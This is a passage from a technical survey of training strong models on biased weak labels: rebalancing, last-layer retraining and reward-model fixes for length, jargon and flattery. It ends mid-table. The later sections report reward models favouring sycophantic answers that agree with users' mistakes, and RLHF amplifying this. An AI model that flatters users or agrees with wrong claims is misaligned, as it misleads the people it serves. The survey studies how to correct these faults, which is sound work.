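All three did worse overall than ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, although the probes occasionally did better on individual datasets. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the strength of regularization did not clearly improve the results.

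These results suggest that a simple classifier won't necessarily correct weak labels just because it uses a strong model's features. They don't show whether reweighting can suppress a distractor, because EleutherAI neither identified a distractor nor balanced any groups. The probes also used the student's original features, which may explain some of their weakness. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results when they fine-tuned the network before training a new head.

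If the supervisor's errors did follow a distractor, relabelling and filtering could make the problem worse. In the two-feature example, a linear probe fitted to the weak labels predicts D on every input, so relabelling would replace the supervisor's labels with D. The 8% of weak labels that differ from the probe's predictions are all correct labels on minority inputs. Filtering would remove them and leave only labels that match D.

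Automatic feature reweighting, a variant of DFR that Hill and colleagues analyse, treats disagreement in the opposite way. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the first-stage model gives to the correct label and γ sets the strength. The same formula with weak labels would give more weight to the 8% that filtering removes. But if the supervisor's errors were random, it would give more weight to the errors. An engineer therefore has to know what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes before deciding what to do with disagreements, and finding out takes some trusted labels.

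### How many trusted labels are enough

For one known distractor, a few hundred trusted labels would probably capture most of the benefit, if they include a few dozen from each minority group. This estimate comes from experiments that used true labels in the first stage, so using weak labels there could increase the number of trusted labels needed.

LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. On CelebA, their balanced set had 92 people in each of four groups. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples (23 blond men on CelebA) produced 67% of the gain on average. On Waterbirds, results became unreliable with fewer than ten worst-group examples.

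Finding those examples can require checking many others. In CelebA's validation set, only about 2% of the men are blond, so an annotator would have to check around 1,100 men to find 23. LaBonte and colleagues reduce this work by comparing the final network with a copy saved earlier in training. They request labels only where the two disagree most, then adjust the existing head instead of training a new one. This required as few as 20 labels and reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. Their version of DFR reached 92.4% and 87.0%. They still used a small set with known groups to choose the settings.

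Each two-valued distractor doubles the number of groups. Five distractors and a yes-or-no task make 64 groups, which would require almost 5,900 labels at 92 per group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this growth as a basic limitation of DFR. Other limitations it lists are that group labels are hard to get and that a few minority examples can't represent the variety within their group.

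When trusted labels go into fine-tuning instead, weak labels can supplement them. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how best to divide a budget between trusted and weak labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using the same two models as EleutherAI's probe experiments. They fine-tuned the student first on weak labels and then on trusted ones. In the results below, ten weak labels cost as much as one trusted label:

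| Budget, in trusted labels | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels were most useful when trusted ones were scarce. Larger students needed fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 256 true labels were enough to bring out most of Llama 3 70B's ability to answer, but they were not reliably enough for Llama 3 8B. Mallen and Belrose did not study distractors, and the best share of weak labels could be lower if the supervisor relied on one.

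If no trusted labels are available, the engineer could fit the head on examples where the supervisor is reliable. In the two-feature example, the supervisor is always right where C and D agree, but fitting the head only to those inputs doesn't work because C and D can't be distinguished on them.

Labels from an easier task don't necessarily solve this, as Canavan and colleagues found with their number-comparison probe. In their preliminary tests on mathematics problems with added distractors, training the probe on additional simple true-or-false datasets made little difference. A reliable set has to include the distractor without letting it predict the right answer. For a rater who prefers long answers, the set could consist of easily checked questions, with padding added to some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones.

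## Rebalancing the training data

Unlike last-layer retraining, rebalancing does not need a small set of trusted labels. The engineer changes how often the student sees each kind of example so that the distractor no longer predicts the label, then trains the student as usual. The distractor stays in the representation, but using it no longer helps the student predict the labels.

With weak labels, the engineer has to decide which label the distractor should stop predicting: the true one or the supervisor's.

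### Weighting, subsampling and group DRO

The standard methods start from the groups, meaning the combinations of label and distractor. Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest one. Group weighting keeps all the data but makes examples from small groups count for more, either by multiplying their loss or by drawing them more often. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight that makes a label Y independent of a distractor Z:

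weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Each example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of label and distractor would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. In the collection of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.475, or about 0.53, and a cow on sand gets 0.25 / 0.025, or 10.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss, so the model minimizes its worst group loss instead of its average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that this fails on its own for large networks, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. With unusually strong regularization or early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points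 on two image tasks and a language task.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the three methods using true labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Group weighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
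| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads because of its results on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the methods' results are hard to distinguish, and subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through its data, while group DRO took 39.

### Two meanings of "balanced"

A distractor can be balanced against either the label or the intended concept. The two methods are equivalent when the labels are true, but with weak labels they have very different effects in the two-feature example, where C and D agree on 80% of inputs and the supervisor copies its label from C 40% of the time and from D otherwise.

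Suppose the engineer somehow knows C and gives the four combinations of C and D equal weight. The regression weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, as they did for the new head. C and D now differ on half the data instead of a fifth. The supervisor is still right only 40% of the time where they differ, so its label accuracy falls from 88% to 70%. The student still answers D on every input, so it is right on 50% of the balanced data. Its PGR is (0.50 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or −0.67, the same as before balancing.

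Balancing C against D works for true labels because they are connected to D only through C. Weak labels are also connected to D directly, because the supervisor uses D, and this balancing does not remove that connection.

The alternative is to balance the weak label against D. This doesn't require knowing C. The weak label contradicts D on 8% of the data, and the engineer raises the weight of these examples until they make up half:

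| Weak label and D | C and D | Weak label | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Agree | Right | 80% | 43.5% |
| Match | Differ | Wrong | 12% | 6.5% |
| Conflict | Differ | Right | 8% | 50% |

Label accuracy rises from 88% to 93.5%. The labels now have a correlation of 0.87 with C and zero with D, and C and D have a correlation of −0.13 with each other. The regression weights therefore satisfy

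a − 0.13b = 0.87

−0.13a + b = 0

The solution has weights of about 0.88 for C and 0.12 for D, the same as for the new head, so the student answers C every time. Group DRO with the same groups gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the student's answers don't change.

Rebalancing also works for a nonlinear student, which LEACE did not help. A network that learns a separate answer for each combination of C and D follows whichever label has more weight for that combination. Where C and D differ, rebalancing raises the correct labels' share of the weight from 40% to 88%. Rebalancing also improves erasure. Ordinary LEACE fitted on the rebalanced data leaves C + 0.13D, as task-conditional LEACE does.

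The drawback is that the result depends on a small part of the data. Only 800 of the 10,000 examples have a label that contradicts D, so subsampling keeps 1,600. Weighting keeps all 10,000, but the estimate is about as noisy as one from 2,900 equally weighted examples. The share of conflicting examples is the minority share multiplied by how often the supervisor uses C. If C and D differed on only 5% of inputs and the supervisor used C only 5% of the time, just 25 examples in 10,000 would conflict. If the supervisor never used C, no examples would conflict and rebalancing would be impossible.

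Balancing also magnifies the effect of any random mistakes among the conflicting examples. If the supervisor gets another tenth of its labels wrong at random, balancing lowers label accuracy from 80% to 69%. With unlimited data, the student's weights are then 0.43 on C and −0.15 on D, so its answers still follow C. With limited data, a large network may instead memorise the mistakes, and doing so reduces the training loss more after balancing.

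Groups built from weak labels may be just as useful for choosing between trained models. Idrissi and colleagues found that knowing the distractor mattered most for this choice. When they selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling and by about 15 for both group DRO and ordinary training. In the two-feature example, a student that answers D agrees with 92% of the weak labels and one that answers C agrees with 88%, so selecting by average agreement gives the wrong student. Selecting by the lowest agreement in any group formed by weak label and D gives the right one, because that figure is zero for the student that answers D and 87% for the one that answers C. This check requires knowing D but no true labels.

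### Minority shares and the student's error

Liu and colleagues have the only theory of weak-to-strong training with this kind of imbalance, and they define groups by the true answer. In their model, the supervisor first learns from data with noisy ground-truth labels, where the minority group's share is s. It then labels new inputs for the student, where the minority's share is u. The minority's share of the test data is t, so t = 0.5 gives both groups equal weight.

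Each input has a core feature z, which determines the right answer, and a group feature, which shows whether the example is typical. For a photograph of a cow, z describes the animal and the group feature shows whether the background is typical. The core feature has many dimensions and the group feature has few.

The supervisor and the student differ in how far they mix the two features together:

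- The supervisor's representation contains z and the products of z with p_T − 1 directions of the group feature.
- The student's representation contains z and the products of z with p_S − 1 directions, where p_S is at most p_T.

Both models can therefore express the right answer using z alone. Neither needs the products, but a model trained on limited data uses them to fit some of the label noise. The student has fewer products, so it can fit less of the noise this way.

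The supervisor's expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

σ²γ × [p_T + (t − s)² × ‖μ_T‖² / v]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the true labels, and γ is the number of core dimensions divided by the number of examples the supervisor learned from. The term p_T accounts for the error from fitting noise with p_T sets of features. The other term accounts for the error from imbalance, which grows with the gap between the minority shares in testing and training, and with the distance μ_T between the two groups in the supervisor's representation, relative to the variance v within each group.

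The student's error is

σ²γ × [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(u − s)μ_T + (t − u)Ξμ_S‖² / v + ν(p_T − 1 − ‖Ξ‖²)(p_S + (t − u)²‖μ_S‖² / v)]

The matrix Ξ measures how far the two models use the same directions of the group feature, and it is zero if they share none. The formula has three parts:

- 1 + ‖Ξ‖² is the fitted noise that the student inherits. It never exceeds p_T, and it is smallest when the models have nothing in common.
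- The part divided by v alone is the cost of imbalance. It depends on the mismatch between the student's data and the supervisor's, u − s, and on the mismatch between the test data and the student's, t − u. The latter matters only through directions that both models use.
- The part multiplied by ν comes from the student's own limited data, where ν is the number of core dimensions divided by the number of weakly labelled examples. It vanishes as weak labels become plentiful.

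If the models share no directions and weak labels are plentiful, the student's error simplifies to

σ²γ × [1 + (u − s)² × ‖μ_T‖² / v]

The best minority share for the student's data is then the supervisor's own share, even if that is very unbalanced. The supervisor's errors in its weights on z and on the products largely cancel at that share, much as a fitted line is most reliable at the average of its data and less reliable further out. A student that can't represent the products averages over them, so it inherits whatever error remains at its own share u.

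Liu and colleagues give the case of s = 0.4 and u = 0.1, tested with equal groups. Writing R for ‖μ_T‖² / v, the supervisor's bracket is p_T + 0.01R and the student's is 1 + 0.09R. The student does worse than its supervisor once R exceeds 12.5 × (p_T − 1), and more weak labels can't prevent it. The table works out this case and three others for p_T = 2 and R = 20, with errors in units of σ²γ:

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
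|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the last two rows, balancing the student's data more than quadruples its error. According to the theory, when the models share no directions, balancing (u = 0.5) does give the student the same error on the majority and minority groups. But with plentiful weak labels, the two errors are also equal at u = 0.1, and both are lower.

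Balancing the student's training data seems to work better when the student and supervisor are more alike. If the supervisor learned from balanced data, balanced data is also best for the student. Otherwise, the best minority-group share for the student lies between the supervisor's share and an even split, depending on how far the student separates the groups along the directions the two models share. In one simulation where the supervisor's share, s, was 0.1, Liu and colleagues found that the best student share, u, rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the groups moved further apart in the student's representation.

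The theory doesn't cover the kind of supervisor that matters most here, one whose errors persist with more data. In the theory, all of the supervisor's errors come from limited data, and γ shrinks towards zero as the supervisor learns from more. Liu and colleagues prove that a supervisor with unlimited data would give exactly the right answers, however unbalanced that data was. But a rater who prefers long answers doesn't lose the preference by rating more of them, and the supervisor in the two-feature example would still have a 12% error rate with unlimited data.

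### Tests on four image datasets

The experiments more closely resemble having a supervisor with a real bias, because an image classifier trained mostly on typical backgrounds learns to use them. Liu and colleagues took five pretrained image models, including DINOv2 and the much smaller ResNet-18, and tested all ten possible pairs, with the less accurate model in each pair as the supervisor. They trained one version of each supervisor on balanced data and another on data with the original imbalance. They then varied the minority share in the student's data while keeping the total size fixed.

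The table counts the pairs in which balancing changed the student's gain over its supervisor, measured by average accuracy on balanced test images:

| Dataset | Task | Distractor | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Biased supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
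| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

More minority examples helped in 36 of 40 comparisons when the supervisor was balanced, much as they do with true labels, but balancing the data reduced the gain in 32 of 40 when the supervisor was biased. It also reduced the gain in worst-group accuracy, which balancing is supposed to protect, in 22 of 30 comparisons. These exclude ImageNet-9, which has no clearly defined worst group.

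Besides the mismatch in the theory, there is a simpler reason to expect this. Balancing a dataset with a 5% minority makes minority images ten times as common, and a biased supervisor is most likely to mislabel those images. Balancing did not hurt the two-feature student because it was already answering D everywhere, but it could hurt a real student that only partly copies its supervisor's errors.

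These results are the best direct evidence on rebalancing with weak labels, but all the models classify images using frozen features. Nobody has repeated the experiment with language models, human raters, or a student whose features can change during training.

They also concern only one of the two meanings of "balanced". Liu and colleagues balanced the true answer against the distractor, which the two-feature example suggests is the less useful choice. They did not try balancing the supervisor's label against the distractor, though this would need no new data because the supervisor's labels and the backgrounds are already known. Until someone tests it, the case for balancing on weak labels rests on the calculation in the two-feature example.

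### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the student on its most confident examples, which doesn't require knowing the groups. They use a loss called generalized cross-entropy, whose gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, where p is again the probability that the student gives to the weak label. As q approaches zero, the two losses become the same. At q = 0.7, the highest setting tried, a label that the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while a label with a probability of 0.05 keeps only 12%.

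The researchers tested the remedy in the two settings where the theory predicts trouble. The figures are average improvements relative to ordinary weak training, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%:

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, unbalanced student data: average accuracy | Worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced student data: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
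| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | n/a | 11.2% | n/a |

On Waterbirds, the remedy's gain over ordinary training was also 3 to 6 percentage points larger than that of the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues. The three comparisons in which average accuracy fell all involved a biased supervisor and the pretrained model MAE.

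When the supervisor is biased, selecting confident examples matters more than the new loss. Retraining on all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.7 to 8.6 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1.5 to 2.4. When only the student's data was unbalanced, the selection and the loss contributed about equally.

The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority, and their weak labels were nearly always right. The remedy therefore removes most of the supervisor's errors, but also most of the evidence that could separate the concept from the distractor. In the two-feature example, the student's output has a size of 1 where C and D agree and 0.2 where they differ, so the confident examples are exactly those where they agree. The labels on these examples are all correct but fit both features equally well, so the retrained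 student will follow whichever feature is more salient to it. The remedy relies on pretraining having made the intended concept more salient than the distractor, which is plausible for birds and a large image model but less plausible when the concept is an answer's quality and the distractor is its length.

The remedy also does the opposite of balancing the weak label against D, since it drops the examples that balancing would emphasise. As with filtering, a few dozen trusted labels on those examples would be enough to tell which approach is better.

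Trusted labels may have influenced the published results. The researchers tried several values for the fraction and for q, and took any validation images they needed from the balanced test set. An engineer with only weak labels might not find settings as good.

### Objections to balancing

Balancing the groups requires group labels for the whole training set, which is a common objection to it. With weak labels this is less of a problem than it seems, because the supervisor's answer already provides half of each group label and the engineer only has to measure the distractor. Balancing the classes alone requires no group labels, and in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues it gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, against 78.8% for subsampling the groups. But it works because the classes in these datasets are unequal in ways that happen to coincide with the groups. In the two-feature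 example, the classes are already equal, so balancing them would do nothing.

Subsampling also throws data away. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on data from pairs of hospitals with different disease rates, so a model could use signs of the hospital to guess the diagnosis. Balancing the rates often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. When the researchers held dataset size fixed, balancing helped more consistently, so lost data explains some of the failures.

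Discarding majority examples sometimes works better than keeping all the data and weighting it. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling worked for networks large enough to fit every training example, while giving the minority more weight failed. They attribute this to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A network can use the distractor for the whole majority and memorise the few exceptions, and once it has memorised them, giving them extra weight doesn't change that. With fewer majority examples, using the distractor avoids less memorisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for linear classifiers with the widest margin, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst group's error when the data has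 heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw the problem with weighting in modern pretrained models. They balanced classes rather than groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training whether they gave the rarer class more weight or sampled it more often. They believe the models overfitted the few minority examples in that class. Subsampling avoided the collapse but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it shrank a minority group that was already small. As a compromise, they discarded part of the larger class and then sampled the smaller one more often. This beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though not on CelebA. All these results used true labels. With weak labels, the model could also memorise the supervisor's random mistakes, which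 is a further reason to prefer subsampling or to stop training early.

A more fundamental objection is that some correlations are worth keeping. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that language models need default assumptions because most texts leave their context unstated. One such assumption is that people are usually happy to receive a gift, and balancing the data until "gift" no longer predicts happiness would remove this reasonable guess.

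The same trade-off exists in the two-feature example when the student gets only a noisy reading of C. With a noise standard deviation of 1, a student that uses this reading alone is right 84% of the time in every group. A student that also uses D optimally is right 89% of the time overall, with 95% accuracy where C and D agree and 62% where they differ. Ignoring D therefore lowers average accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy on the minority, where C and D differ, by 22. This is worthwhile only if the student will be used on inputs where the correlation breaks down.

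Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing can ever be complete. For example, if "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative, each word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorise the pairs without learning what "not" means. Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from. They suggest training models on richer contexts, letting them decline to answer when a text is ambiguous, and using fewer training examples. However, they accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations, and they agree that social stereotypes are worth balancing away. Their argument is strongest against trying to balance everything and much weaker against balancing one distractor that an engineer has identified and doesn't want the student to use.

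Even with one distractor, whether balancing works depends on how the data were generated. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks on true labels to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with coloured noise as the distractor. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%, but when the colour depended jointly on the digit and the distractor, worst-group accuracy after balancing was zero. Balancing also fell short when the images contained a second, unbalanced distractor.

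They had mixed results predicting whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, with altered spellings of common words as the distractor. Balancing cut accuracy from 66% to 57% when each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Some of that drop came from losing the shortcut, because on reviews without the correlation the balanced model was slightly more accurate (58% against 56%), and its worst-group accuracy was 40%, compared with 9% for the unbalanced model.

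Schrouff and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of cause and effect. A digit determines what its image looks like, so balanced images resemble images from a world without the correlation. With reviews, the text determines the rating, and selecting reviews by their rating creates a new association between the distractor and the rest of the text. Weak labels are always determined by the input, because the supervisor computes them from it. The conditions under which Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing succeeds therefore don't hold for a supervisor that uses the distractor. But those conditions are sufficient, not necessary. In the two-feature example, the new association is the correlation of −0.13 between C and D, and the student still gets every answer right.

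The association can still cause problems when engineers combine balancing with other methods. On the reviews, a penalty on predictions that depended on the distractor worked well with the original data but worse with balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't balance data by default.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a case where balanced data prevented a model from learning the task. Small transformers were trained to decide whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was the parity of the largest number, and the models were tested on lists where it gives the wrong answer. A two-layer model never solved the task when the shortcut matched the true label on half the training examples, but solved it in 77% of runs when the shortcut matched on 90%. One-layer models showed the opposite pattern and kept relying on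 the shortcut. All these models had to learn the concept from scratch, whereas a pretrained student usually represents it already, so the result may not carry over to weak-to-strong training.

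## Length, format and flattery in human preference labels

Weak-to-strong experiments usually use a small model in place of human supervisors. With preference labels, human raters supervise directly by reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one.

A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is usually a pretrained language model with one added linear layer, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

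P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the reward model raises the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. Developers then train a chatbot to write high-scoring answers, or have it write N answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection). Both methods select for high scores, so they can turn a slight bias in the reward model into a strong one in the chatbot's answers.

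Most preference data has no true labels, so researchers can't calculate a PGR for it. They instead measure agreement with held-out raters, or accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which pairs better answers with worse ones. Studies of how to correct reward models use ordinary preference data, some of it labelled by AI models, rather than labels from a deliberately weakened supervisor.

### Evidence of bias

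OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In its test set, raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *ODIN* (2024). An ordinary reward model trained on this collection matched the raters' choice in 86.8% of pairs where they chose the longer answer, but in only 39.3% of pairs where they chose the shorter one, which is worse than chance.

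Longer answers may be better, so these figures alone don't show that length is a distractor. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated such features from quality by changing one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. People preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while four reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did (89.5%).

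The reward models' bias toward jargon may have come from their training data, where raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. People dislike jargon when the answers are otherwise the same, so it probably appeared alongside something the raters valued, such as expertise.

Confident tone and agreement with the user also raise scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' preference for those answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise judge correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*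 (2026) compared 64 agreeing answers with 64 correcting ones for each prompt containing a user's mistake, and found that the agreeing answers scored higher on average for a significant share of prompts.

Hiring more raters doesn't necessarily reduce bias in preference labels. Raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

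### Separating length inside the model

Chen and colleagues' method, ODIN, needs only preference pairs and the number of tokens in each answer. It gives the reward model two linear heads on the same representation, one for quality and one for length, and trains them together:

1. The sum of the two scores learns to predict the raters' choices.
2. An extra loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards 1.
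3. A penalty keeps the two heads' weight vectors perpendicular.
4. After training, the engineer discards the length head and trains the chatbot on the quality score alone.

With Q for the quality score, S for the length score and L for the number of tokens, the loss in the second step is

|corr(Q, L)| − corr(S, L)

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while agreement with held-out raters fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Agreement rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where raters chose the shorter answer and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the rest.

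Those last figures imply that substantial length bias remained. The quality head scored the longer answer higher in 82.4% of the pairs where raters chose the longer answer and in 54.6% of the others, or about 73% of all pairs. The ordinary model did so in about 78% of pairs, and raters chose the longer answer in 66%. Evidently, a model's scores can have zero correlation with length across all answers and still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

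Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with a published method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the second measure matters more for it.

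Their own method edits the representation. They collected correct answers to GSM8K problems, had a language model pad each one, and took the difference between the average activations for padded and unpadded answers. They then deleted that direction just before the reward head. This is the plain deletion that preceded LEACE, fitted on pairs in which length varies and correctness doesn't. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one:

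| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after | Padded correct answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

The older model identified correct answers only when they were padded. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to discourage verbosity, and those models penalise length so much that they often score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Deleting the direction reduced both the bias towards length and the bias against it. Average accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from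 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same technique failed for agreement with the user. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement also carries useful information. A length direction can be found from pairs of responses that are both right or both wrong, but whether it is right to agree with a user depends on what the user said.

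*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead adjusts the weights in a reward model that combines scores on a written rubric, including a score for sycophancy. The language model Gemma provided the preference labels, guided by a constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. An engineer can also require the weight on every undesirable behaviour to be zero or negative. This needs no new labels, but the rubric must measure those behaviours.

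Fixes for sycophancy can also be narrow. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports that training on synthetic examples teaches models to keep their answers under follow-up pressure but generalises poorly to other forms of pressure.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, rebalance the data without naming any distractor. The name stands for robust reward model. They started with 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which the chosen answer was longer, and proceeded as follows:

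1. For each prompt, borrow the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts picked at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each borrowed one, and label the prompt's own answer as better.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with one another, and label each pair a tie.
4. Take half of the new pairs at random, keep those the ordinary reward model misjudges by at least 0.2 in probability, and retrain on these and the original pairs.

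An answer borrowed from another prompt can be long and neatly formatted and still be rejected, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label. In the resulting 2.4 million pairs, chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

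Chatbots trained with Liu, Xiong and colleagues' new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the ordinary one. The chatbots' win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. With ODIN, answers averaged 1,559 characters and the win rate was 48.3%. The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers as a distractor. In best-of-N selection, their reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to favour answers with this phrase.

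An answer written for one question nearly always fits it better than an answer to another, so the added labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of quality. This is an advantage when the supervisor is weak, but the labels teach the model only whether an answer is on topic. The original pairs remain in the data, and a large model could learn to use length only when both answers fit the prompt. To test for this, one could compare accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better with accuracy on the rest, as Chen and colleagues did.

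### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewritten answers for training. They took preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They labelled the original chosen answer as better and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, in some cases including ordinary conversations. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

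| Feature | How often the models preferred it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |

RewardBench scores barely changed. With only 100 test pairs per feature, the changes in disagreement are clearly different from zero only for vagueness and jargon. The increases for flattery and lists still make sense, since the original models had preferred these features no more than people did. In the rewritten pairs, the feature is always added to the rejected answer, so a model can learn to penalize it when it should ignore it. Adding the feature to the chosen answer equally often would avoid this.

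The methods so far try to weaken features that shouldn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts this with strengthening the features that should. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do the latter with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
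2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, which gives pairs whose order is known.
3. The engineer places these pairs and the original ones under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
4. The reward model trains on the original data and on the new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds uncertain or gets wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which makes edits that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and extra punctuation. With Gemma-3-27B writing the new answers for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the results were:

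| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
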